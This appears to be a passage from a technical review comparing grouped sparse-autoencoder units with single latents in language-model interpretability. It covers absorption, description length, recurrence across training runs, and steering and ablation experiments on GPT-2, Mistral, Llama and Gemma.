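The table compares SASA with the best of the TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on each measure. All the models have 24,576 decoder columns and 120 active coordinates per token.

| Measure | SASA | Best standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (higher is better) | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Description score (higher is better) | 83.2% | 88.4% |
| Concept-family absorption (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
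| First-letter absorption (lower is better) | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Predicting the family member (higher is better) | 86.2% | 68.9% |

The reconstruction score measures how well GPT-2 predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. The original activation scores 100% and a vector of zeros scores 0%. The three standard SAEs each scored 99.6% or 99.7%. SASA scored slightly lower, with a shortfall from 100% three to four times as large as theirs.

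*Absorption.* Chanin and colleagues measured absorption on first letters, as with the "short" latent that took over from "begins with S". Dalili and Mahdavi extended the test to ten concept families: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. For each family, they

1. train a linear classifier on GPT-2's activations to recognise the family, which gives a direction for it;
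2. choose the family's main units, adding one at a time for as long as each raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03;
3. measure how much of the activation's projection onto the family direction comes from other units when the main units fall short.

This test doesn't automatically count a split family as absorbed. With one clean latent per weekday and equally common days, each latent would raise F1 by at least 0.08, so all seven would be main units. But if a member made up less than about 6% of the family's examples, the rule would drop its latent even if it were clean, and that member could then count as absorbed. A group that covers the whole family avoids this problem, so SASA's advantage may partly reflect how the test treats rare members.

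SASA had the lowest average family absorption at all nine combinations of three widths and three sparsity levels, although the gap was small at the widest and densest setting (58.1% versus 58.6%). On first letters, it had the lowest average absorption in only four of the nine. For example, with 49,152 columns and 120 active coordinates, a TopK SAE had 13.2% absorption and SASA had 16.6%. A first letter may well need only one direction, in which case there is little reason to expect a group to do better.

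### Predicting the member of a family

Groups have their largest advantage in predicting which member of a family a text mentions, such as which weekday. Dalili and Mahdavi rank units by how well they detect the family as a whole. They then train a classifier to name the member from the selected units' coordinates, and test it on new examples. Every model is limited to six decoder columns, enough for one SASA group or up to six latents, because a group gives the classifier six coordinates while a latent gives it only one.

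However, the rule for choosing units favours groups, because a unit is eligible only if it activates on at least half of the family's examples. A latent that fires only on Mondays fails if the days are about equally common, even though it identifies Monday perfectly. Six such latents, each for a different day, would identify all seven days, because none of them would fire on the seventh. The test therefore shows that a group that detects a family encodes which member is present better than latents that detect the family. It doesn't compare the group with the six latents that would predict the member best.

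The results suggest that this rule did limit the SAEs. With 12,288 columns and 30 active coordinates, all three SAE designs had exactly the same accuracy with a budget of 24 columns as with six, as expected if six or fewer latents were eligible. At the main setting, increasing the budget to 24 columns raised SASA's accuracy from 86.2% to 94.8% and the best SAE's from 68.9% to 86.7%, so the gap shrank from 17 points to 8. The group still has some advantage, but a fair estimate of its size would need the excluded latents as a baseline.

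### Block width and the Mistral comparison

Shrinking SASA's blocks from six coordinates to two raised family absorption from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the 46.4% of the best standard SAE. First-letter absorption rose much less, from 11.3% to 13.9%. Two coordinates are enough to represent a ring, so SASA's advantage on families seems to depend more on fitting larger or less regular structures, such as countries or animals, into a single block than on keeping rings whole.

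Dalili and Mahdavi also varied block width in smaller models with 12,288 columns, and wider blocks weren't always better. With 30 active coordinates, narrowing the blocks from six coordinates to two cut first-letter absorption from 14.9% to 7.7% but raised family absorption from 7.9% to 19.3%. With 120 active coordinates and a prediction budget of 24 columns, blocks of two predicted the family member correctly 92.4% of the time, blocks of four or six 95.7%, and blocks of eight 91.4%. The best standard SAE reached 84.5% under the same eligibility rule, so even pairs of coordinates that switch on together predicted the member better than latents did.

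On Mistral 7B, average first-letter absorption was 66.1% for a published SAE and 25.9% for SASA. Full absorption, in which all the main latents are off and another latent takes over, was 17.0% for the published SAE and 4.4% for SASA. But the published SAE is much less sparse than SASA. In the GPT-2 experiments, BatchTopK's average absorption rose from 9.1% at an L0 of 60 to 32.4% at 240, so much of the Mistral difference could come from the difference in sparsity.

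The Mistral models also differ in how compactly they represent months. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents and 8 SASA groups that respond to month names. The 12 dominant latents accounted for 28% of the 77 latents' total activation, while two groups with 16 columns in total accounted for 67% of the 8 groups' total norm. This comparison isn't matched either, but it fits Bhalla and colleagues' finding that SAEs usually spread a shape over many latents.

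### The case for one description per latent

Single latents did better on the description test, and they have practical advantages that no score measures. Each has one label and one activation strength, so someone can search a list of labels for "Monday" and compare how often that latent fires in two collections of text. With a weekday group, they would first have to work out which part of the group's plane means Monday.

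*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) uses the term independent additivity for the requirement that the explanation of several active latents together should be the sum of their separate explanations. Otherwise a reader has to learn the combinations. Five latents have 31 possible combinations with at least one active, and ten have 1,023.

Often far fewer sets of latents are active in practice than are possible. If five latents tile a ring and only neighbours overlap, there are ten active sets: five single latents and five pairs. Ayonrinde and colleagues also allow a group to count as one unit. For example, latents may form a tree in which a child is active only if its parent is, and they argue that a reader can understand each tree separately as a multidimensional feature. They mention subspaces whose coordinates all switch on together as an especially interesting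 case. When groups are the units, explanations add up between groups but not necessarily within one.

How easy it is to search also depends on whether the labels are right. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for the latents that Gemma 2 2B uses to answer questions about countries, such as their capitals and currencies. They linked latents that fire together across layers into components and read the latents' descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE latents. GPT-4o mini had written these descriptions by summarising the texts that activate each latent.

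Many components had descriptions that shared a theme. But for prompts about Spain, no component contained a latent whose description mentioned Spain. Some components for the word "beautiful" included latents described as being about Scotland, and some for translation languages had descriptions about programming. Deng and colleagues concluded that keyword search over descriptions can't reliably find comparable components. For the country questions, they chose components by how removing them changed the model's answers.

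They attribute the misleading labels to latents that respond to several unrelated things. A description based on general text could also miss what a latent contributes in a particular prompt. Either way, the finding weakens the case for finding latents by searching their labels, but it doesn't show that groups are easier to describe. Nobody wrote and scored a description of a whole component, and a summary of the examples that activate it most strongly could mislead in the same way.

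### Counting the bits

A different reply to the case for single latents is that many narrow latents may take longer to describe than one group and its coordinates. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the SAE as a code for sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. The cost per token is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, where *D* is the number of latents and *B* the number of bits for each strength. The logarithm is the cost of naming an active latent. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, 7 bits per strength gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 entries of the activation at the same precision takes 5,376.

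The sparsest code doesn't always take the fewest bits to describe. Suppose two concepts are each present on 10% of tokens. An SAE can use one latent for each, or add a third for the combination and let only one of the three fire at a time. The third latent always lowers L0. But if the concepts are independent, it raises the number of bits needed to specify which latents are on from 0.938 to 0.954 per token. If they occur together on 8% of tokens, it lowers the number to 0.685. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose using description length to test when splitting is worthwhile. They tried this on handwritten digits, but not on a language model. The SAE with the shortest description length had latents for pen strokes instead of whole digits or tiny fragments.

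The formula extends to groups if we pay once to name the block and then for each coordinate, which takes 8 bits because it also needs a sign. For one weekday token and a dictionary of 24,576 columns, the cost is:

| Representation of the weekday | Bits |
|---|---|
| One latent per day, one active | 22 |
| One block of two coordinates | 30 |
| Three latents that capture the ring, two active | 43 |
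| One block of six coordinates | 60 |
| Many overlapping latents, four active | 86 |

Representing a ring with a group takes fewer active coordinates than representing it with diluted latents, but more than with cleanly shattered ones. Bhalla and colleagues found that dilution is typical, which gives some support to using groups. But the block has to be about the right size, because a block of six has four more coordinates than a plane needs.

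The table leaves out the effort of learning what the latents mean. Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore the bits needed to describe the decoder because it is described only once, so those bits are negligible over enough tokens. For a human reader, learning what the latents mean may be most of the work. Tiling a circle finely can take dozens of latents, each with its own label, while one block needs a label and a map of its plane.

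For whole activations, the formula gives single latents a shorter code than groups, at least on GPT-2. With 12,288 columns, a TopK SAE with an L0 of 30 had a reconstruction score of 98.7%, slightly above SASA's 98.5% with 120 active coordinates. The SAE's code takes about 620 bits per token and SASA's about 1,180. The formula gives only a rough upper bound, and a better code would use fewer bits on coordinates that barely vary. Fel and colleagues' fuller measure favoured small blocks on a vision model. So description length doesn't yet favour groups in general.

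### Whether groups recur across training runs

If two SAEs trained on the same activations learn different latents, a description of a latent in one may not apply to the other. The problem grows with width. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed and found matches for 91.8% of latents at a width of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, though the widest SAEs also had twice as many active latents. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a match rate of 93.3% for an SAE with 15 latents and cites a rate of about 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for large SAEs.

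Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved shapes could explain much of this. A ring can be tiled equally well in many ways, so different runs may divide the same ring at different points. They offer this as an interpretation and didn't compare runs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) similarly predicts that the random start and the penalty will affect agreement on directions within a shared subspace more than agreement on the subspace itself.

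In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64, changing only the random initialisation. They count a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE has a latent with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. The unstable latents fired less often and mattered less for reconstruction, and their descriptions more often referred to fragments of words.

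The unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but the space they spanned did. The main directions of the unstable latents in one run accounted for the unstable latents in other runs almost as well as those runs' own main directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had their own directions and 20 shared a single plane. Latents for the 80 reappeared almost every time, while latents for the 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time. They caution that this shows one way instability can arise, which may not explain every unstable latent.

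This is the best evidence that subspaces recur when latents don't, but the subspaces are far larger than any concept group. One SAE has about 1,600 unstable latents, and their span has an effective dimension about 60% that of the activation space. A random subspace of that size contains about 60% of the squared length of an arbitrary vector, while a random plane in 768 dimensions contains about 0.3%. Finding a weekday plane again would therefore be much more striking, but the study did not look for one.

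The matching rule would also miss the kind of instability that Bhalla and colleagues describe. Its cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees. If two runs each tile the same ring with seven evenly spaced latents, every latent in one run is within 26 degrees of a latent in the other, wherever the boundaries fall. All seven would therefore count as stable, even if one run's "Monday" latent overlapped both the "Monday" and "Tuesday" latents in the other.

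Single latents can also be stable across runs. In SAEs with an L1 penalty and an L0 of 62, only 0.3% of latents were unstable, although these SAEs explained 83.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89.2% for TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues also built an SAE from the latents that reappeared most often across runs. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. Both methods keep the single latent as the unit, but a latent that recurs in every run can still cover only one piece of a ring.

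Testing for recurrence also reveals a failure that description scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language, the latents could still get high description scores, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. No one has yet run either check on trained blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA from several seeds and found fairly similar absorption scores, but didn't report whether the same groups reappeared. A direct test would match blocks between runs by the overlap of their subspaces and compare the match rate with that of single latents, using thresholds equally hard to meet by chance.

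## Intervention experiments: steering and ablating groups and single latents

A group that reappeared in every training run could still have no effect on the language model's output. Researchers test for an effect by changing an activation partway through the model's computation and measuring how the predictions change. Several experiments show that editing groups this way works, but very few compare it with editing single latents.

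### The operations

Let *h* be the activation, $w_i$ the decoder direction of latent *i*, and $z_i(h)$ its strength. The simplest edit adds one decoder direction at a chosen strength α:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, w_i$$

Clamping sets the latent to a fixed strength *c*, whatever its strength was before:

$$h' = h + (c - z_i(h))\,w_i$$

Setting *c* to zero ablates the latent. Both edits move the activation along one line and keep the part of *h* that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Some experiments instead replace *h* with the SAE's edited reconstruction. This discards the reconstruction error, so the output may shift even if no latent changes.

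To ablate a group *G*, one can either switch off its latents or remove the whole subspace that their decoder directions span:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in G} z_i(h)\,w_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = (I - P)\,h$$

*P* is the projection onto the subspace. Suppose Monday is at (5, 0) on the weekday ring and the Monday latent has an activation of 4.5. Ablating the latent leaves (0.5, 0), while ablating the plane removes the ring and anything else stored in that plane.

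If the columns of a matrix *V* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, one can set the group's coordinates to a chosen list of values *c*:

$$h' = (I - P)\,h + V c$$

When a concept's values lie on a curve, and γ(*a*) gives the group coordinates of value *a*, one can also move the activation from *a* to *b*:

$$h' = h + V\big(\gamma(b) - \gamma(a)\big)$$

Taking *b* through the intermediate values moves the activation along the curve. On a ring of radius 1, for example, Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday, three days later, is at (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.05, 0.22), and its distance from the centre is only 22% of the radius. The midpoint of the arc is at the full radius, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. The straight line's midpoint is closer to the ring when the days are closer together, at 62% of the radius for days two apart and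 90% for adjacent days.

Turning the Monday latent down while turning the Thursday latent up follows the straight line between the two days. If a researcher instead passes through the Tuesday and Wednesday latents, the radius never drops below 90% of the ring's. A researcher who knows the order of the seven latents can therefore stay close to the ring without computing a plane. The choice of path matters only for intermediate values, because every path ends at the same point.

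### What a fair comparison needs

Larger edits usually have larger effects, so a comparison between a group and a single latent should scale both edits to the same length. Adding *n* perpendicular decoder directions at strength *s* moves the activation by $s\sqrt{n}$, and adding *n* nearly identical ones moves it by almost *ns*. Without scaling, four latents at strength 10 can move it between two and four times as far as one.

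The comparison should also use the same number of directions, so a group with eight dimensions should be compared with eight latents, chosen as carefully as the group was. Comparing it with the best single latent tests only whether one latent is enough.

Arad and colleagues, cited in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025), found that the latents that detect a concept in the input are distinct from those that control it in the output. They argue that single latents can steer well if researchers choose them by their effect on the output. A baseline latent chosen only because it fires on the concept may therefore make single latents look worse than they are.

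Random controls are easy to beat. A random eight-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space contains about 0.2% of the squared length of an arbitrary activation, so removing it changes almost nothing. In steering, a random vector of the same length as the steering vector controls for the size of the intervention, but it is nearly perpendicular to most of the directions that later layers use. Beating these controls can show that a group's subspace is related to the concept, but showing that the group is the better unit requires a comparison with latents for the same concept.

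Finally, an edit can change the target concept by disrupting the model's behavior in general. Side effects are easiest to compare between edits that change the target concept by the same amount, since a stronger edit will often change the concept more and also cause more side effects.

### Rings in date arithmetic

Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their rings to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They edited the activation on the day or month token and checked whether the answer changed to match. For weekdays, they

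1. reduced the activations on that token to their top five principal components;
2. fitted a linear map *B* from these five numbers to a circle, so that day *a* lands near $\mathrm{circle}(a) = (\cos 2\pi a/7,\ \sin 2\pi a/7)$;
3. replaced the activation with the average over all prompts, except that its position in the fitted plane became that of a new day *a′*.

With *W* for the matrix of the five components, $\bar h$ for the average activation, and $B^{+}$ for the pseudoinverse of *B*, which turns a point on the circle back into component values, the edit is

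$$h' = \bar h + W^{\top} B^{+}\big(\mathrm{circle}(a') - B W \bar h\big)$$

The edit needs only the new day's label, not an activation from a prompt about that day. Replacing the rest of the activation with its average removes other information about the old day that the model might use. The number of days to add is on a different token, so the model can still use it.

The experiment included 294 such edits for weekdays and 1,584 for months. The measure was the difference in logits (the model's raw scores for possible next tokens) between the original answer and the new one. In early layers, the ring edit worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day. Its effect dropped around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token.

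The ring edit also usually worked better than swapping all five principal components, even though the fitted plane lies inside the space those components span. This is probably because the ring edit averaged out the rest of the activation, while the five-component edit left it unchanged, including other traces of the old day. The comparison is therefore better evidence that averaging out the rest helps than that two dimensions are better than five.

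These results show that a position in a plane is enough to set the day. They leave open whether the plane is a better unit than seven latents, one for each day, because there was no baseline in which a Monday latent was switched off and a Tuesday latent switched on.

In a second experiment, Engels and colleagues went beyond the seven points and moved the activation in layer 5 of Mistral over a grid of 100 angles and 21 radii, from 0 to twice the ring's radius. They recorded which day had the highest logit at each position and concluded that the model encodes the day in the angle. If so, the smaller radius along the straight path may matter little for this task, at least until the activation gets close to the centre.

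Seven labels alone wouldn't predict the model's answer at positions that no day occupies. But the angular pattern doesn't prove that the model adds days by rotating. The model could instead compare the activation with seven separate day directions in the plane and look up the answer for the best match. This lookup would also divide the plane into wedges, because moving a point further from the centre doesn't change which direction matches best.

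### Steps between centroids

Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along several shapes in layer 19. For each concept, they kept enough principal components to explain 90% of the variance and divided the concept's range into 5 to 10 bins. They then calculated each bin's centroid and placed 5 to 10 evenly spaced points on the straight line between each pair of neighbouring centroids. Finally, they added each point's offset from the overall mean to the activation of one base prompt.

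For temperature, the prompt was a sentence such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside, which is", and the outputs measured were the probabilities of seven words from "freezing" to "burning". For colours, the model had to name the colour of a hex code. In both cases the probabilities changed smoothly and predictably along the path.

Short steps between neighbouring centroids stay close to a curve, as the 90% figure for neighbouring weekdays shows. But the experiment doesn't include a direct straight path between distant values for comparison, so it doesn't show that following the curve matters. One would also expect smooth changes in probability from moving gradually along a single line, at least for a concept like temperature.

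The edit is harder to interpret for a ring because it adds a new position to the one the base prompt already has. A base prompt from the middle of the temperature range probably sits near the mean, so its own position adds little, but no weekday sits near the mean of a ring. Taken literally, adding Monday's offset to a Thursday prompt would put the activation between Tuesday and Wednesday, at 45% of the ring's radius.

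Bhalla and colleagues also argue that steering a single latent is often brittle because it pushes the activation off the curve, and they offer this as an explanation for earlier negative results. Their own steering experiment doesn't use latents, so it can't confirm the explanation.

### Groups that span layers

Deng and colleagues provide the clearest comparison with single latents. They steered Gemma 2 2B with components, which are groups of latents that fire together across layers. Their three tasks each combine a concept with a relation. The country task asks for the capital, currency or language of 10 countries, and the translation task asks for 11 English words in Spanish, French or German. The verb task asks for a synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalised form or first letter of 8 verbs. Gemma answers every prompt correctly without edits.

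Ablating one component has a recognisable effect. On a prompt about the capital of China, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China component, its top answer became "Madrid", followed by "Warsaw" and "Rome", all still capitals. Without the capital-city component, its top answer was "the", and "China" and "Beijing" each had a probability of about 6–7%.

To steer, they ablated the component for the prompt's concept or relation and raised every latent in another component to a set proportion of its highest recorded activation. They tested this on prompts worded differently from those used to find the components. An edit counted as successful if the model gave the answer that the new component implied. For example, on a prompt about China's currency, they replaced the China and currency components with those for Nigeria and language, and the model answered "English" with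 96% probability.

| Task and unit | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts, components | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Country facts, one latent each | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Translation, components | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verbs, components | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The components beat single latents on country facts by 10 to 15 percentage points. Steering 10 countries between three relations gives 60 cases, so the smallest gap, 10 points, is about six cases. Steering every country to every other gives 270 cases, and the gap there is about 35 cases. The cases also share the same few components, so they aren't independent.

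The baseline was the one latent whose ablation changed the next-token probabilities most. This is a reasonable criterion, but a latent whose removal disrupts an answer isn't necessarily the one that best promotes it. A component can also contain latents in many layers. The China component spans nearly all the layers, whereas the baseline edits one latent in one layer and leaves the concept intact elsewhere. The component edit therefore changes more latents in more layers and probably makes a larger total change. Fairer baselines would be one strong latent in each layer, or as many latents as the component has but not linked to each other.

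About five out of six changes of country or relation needed only one latent each. Deng and colleagues conclude that concepts are spread over populations of latents. The results support that, but they don't show that any concept needs several dimensions within one layer.

In the verb task, steering this kind of group never changed the relation to synonym, antonym or past tense, but it changed the relation to first letter in 81% of cases. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model handles the broader relations in its attention heads, which move information between tokens, and has no dedicated set of latents for them. The components for some verbs were also unreliable. When they steered towards the past tense of "sink", the model produced "sought" and "slid", so the component may have represented words that begin with S. The results also depend on the kind of latent. In a trial with transcoders,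 which are related networks that imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations, steering succeeded only about 27% of the time.

Deng and colleagues measured the side effects of ablating components. Ablating the country components left accuracy on other country questions and on verbs at 100% and reduced accuracy on translation to 93%. Ablating the verb components reduced accuracy on all three tasks to between 63% and 73%, even for verb questions that didn't involve the ablated components. They didn't report the same measurements for single latents, so components might steer better but also cause more side effects. In preliminary tests, ablating the frequently active latents, which the components leave out, made the output incoherent.

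### Trained blocks in Mistral

Dalili and Mahdavi tested a SASA model with eight coordinates per block on layer 8 of Mistral 7B. They chose the block whose length best separated month names from other tokens, and chose a weekday block the same way. Each prompt gives a sentence and then repeats it up to the month or weekday name, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They edited the activation at "Monday" and measured the total probability of all weekday names at the end of the prompt.

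For ablation, they projected out the block's eight-dimensional subspace. For steering, they replaced the name in the first sentence with an unrelated noun such as "lamp", then changed the activation at that noun by adding the block's average contribution on month or weekday names.

| Prompt and edit | Month names | Weekday names |
|---|---|---|
| Name present, no edit | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Remove the chosen block's subspace | 40.9% | 45.2% |
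| Remove the next-best block for the concept | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Subtract a random vector of equal length | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| Noun present, no edit | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Add the block's average vector | 34.6% | 52.0% |
| Add it at double strength | 78.7% | 80.1% |
| Add the next-best block's vector at double strength | 7.2% | 11.3% |

The controls match the size of the edits, and the difference between the chosen block and the next-best one is large. SASA's training seems to have put most of what this edit can affect into one block per concept. Detecting months was also enough to find a block that steers towards them, although a single latent can detect a concept without steering towards it.

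The ablation still left almost half of the probability on month names. If we take the 5.6% for noun prompts as a rough floor, the ablation removed about 56% of the effect of naming a month, and about 53% for weekdays. The remaining effect may come from information outside the block's subspace, or from information the model passed to later tokens before layer 8. Replacing the whole activation at the name, as Engels and colleagues did, would show how much of the effect any edit at that point could remove.

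The steering test edits the activations along only one direction. The steering vector is an average over all the month names, and averaging points spaced evenly around a ring cancels the differences between them, leaving what the months have in common. Adding it is just like adding the decoder direction of a single latent. The score counts any month as a success, so a latent that fires on all month names might do just as well. A test that used the plane would set the block's coordinates to those of March and check that the model predicts March instead of another month.

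Dalili and Mahdavi also moved activations around rings of days and months, which changed the model's calendar predictions. But those rings come from the principal components of the raw activations. Neither test includes a single SAE latent, so the tests show that the blocks affect the output but not that they are better units than latents.

The steering vectors were fairly specific to their concepts. On weekday prompts, the month vector at double strength raised the probability of month names from 0.6% to 56.8%, while weekday names rose only from 5.0% to 8.7%. On month prompts, the weekday vector raised weekday names to 43.4%. These checks cover only the two calendar concepts and do not measure how the edits affect unrelated text.

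### Evidence for single latents, and against them

Clusters don't always behave as units. A small experiment on GPT-2 small clustered latents with correlated attribution scores, using prompts that asked which sport an athlete plays. It kept 175 latents that contributed on every prompt, and four clusters had at least ten members. Steering one to four latents in the negative direction lowered the probability of the correct sport by about the same amount whether the latents came from one cluster or several.

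This comparison is fairer than most of the positive ones because both kinds of set had the same number of latents, each edited at the same strength. At a middle strength, editing more latents did more damage, but the trend reversed when the strength of each was divided by the number of latents. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, an edit of four latents is about twice as long as an edit of one without this division, and about half as long with it. Dividing by the square root of the number of latents would have kept the length about equal.

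This result is evidence against treating every cluster of latents with correlated contributions as a functional unit, but it provides little evidence about groups like the latents that represent weekdays in a ring. Latents that contribute on every prompt may respond mostly to the prompts' shared wording, and a cluster with correlated contributions needn't represent one concept, let alone a multidimensional one.

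Mueller and colleagues generated sentences from an artificial grammar that sets the voice, tense, sentiment and subject area of each one, and trained several SAE designs on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most latents tracked at most one of these four concepts, but each concept was spread over many latents, so a single latent captured only part of it. Classifiers kept improving until they could use at least ten latents.

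They then steered with one latent at a time, choosing it by a gradient-based estimate of how much it contributed to the score of a classifier for the target concept in the model's final layer. Steering a latent generally affected many concepts, even when the concepts were uncorrelated in the SAE's training data, but different latents acted on disjoint subspaces.

A toy example shows one way this can happen. Suppose two latents have decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and later layers read tense along (0.8, 0.6) and sentiment along (0.6, 0.8). Although the decoder directions are perpendicular, adding the first latent at strength 1 shifts tense by 0.8 and sentiment by 0.6. Adding the first at 2.86 and the second at −2.14 shifts tense by 1 and leaves sentiment unchanged.

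Editing several latents together can therefore give control that no single latent provides. However, this edit is almost three times as long as the single-latent edit that shifts tense by the same amount, and it may disturb other concepts. Any set of latents that let the researcher cancel the side effects would give the same benefit, even if the latents didn't represent one concept and no clustering method would group them.

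SASA's blocks overlap little in the GPT-2 model, but steering one block could still affect the concepts in other blocks. Mueller and colleagues' experiment steers single latents, so it shows a weakness that groups might fix but doesn't test whether they do.

### Subspaces learned from labelled data

Researchers who already know which concept they want to change don't need an SAE to find the subspace. They can subtract the average activation for the concept's old value and add the average for the new one. On an ideal weekday ring, this moves a Monday activation exactly to Tuesday. Engels and colleagues use labels in a similar way, but they impose a circular shape on them.

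Distributed alignment search learns the subspace from the effects of interventions. It takes pairs of prompts, swaps the part of the activation that lies in a candidate subspace, and adjusts the subspace by gradient descent until the swap changes the answer as intended. This turns the definition of a representation space that Engels and colleagues considered into a training objective. But any subspace that changes the answer does well in training, so the method might find one that the model doesn't normally use. Researchers still need to test the subspace on prompts it wasn't fitted to.

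On Mueller and colleagues' artificial sentences, classifiers trained on labels identified the four concepts much better than the best-matching SAE latents did. They recommend supervised methods when the concepts are known in advance, and say this agrees with the recommendations of two 2025 benchmarks, AxBench and MIB. AxBench, which compares methods for steering language models, is subtitled "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". If the aim is only to control a known concept, a group of latents therefore has to beat these baselines as well as single latents.

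Most methods in Mueller and colleagues' study, including those supervised with labels, got worse at separating two concepts when their correlation in the training data was above 0.5. For example, a subspace fitted to weekday names in office emails could easily include information about meetings.

Engels and colleagues directly compared a subspace derived from labels with one derived from a group of SAE latents. They took the plane that their clustering had found in layer 8 of Mistral, fitted a circle inside it using the weekday labels, and repeated the edits on the date arithmetic task. The new answer's logit was on average 2.01 higher than the original answer's with this plane, and 2.58 higher with the plane fitted directly to the task's activations. These differences correspond to odds of about 7 to 1 and 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer.

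The SAE plane also transferred better between layers. When applied to layer 6, the SAE plane from layer 8 still favoured the new answer by 2.32, or about 10 to 1, while the fitted plane from layer 8 had almost no effect. A plausible reason is that the fitted plane relied on details of the task's activations in one layer, whereas the SAE was trained on much more varied text. This is the best evidence here that a group found in an SAE can locate a plane that the model uses, although it comes from one task in one model, and labels still determined where each day went within the SAE plane.
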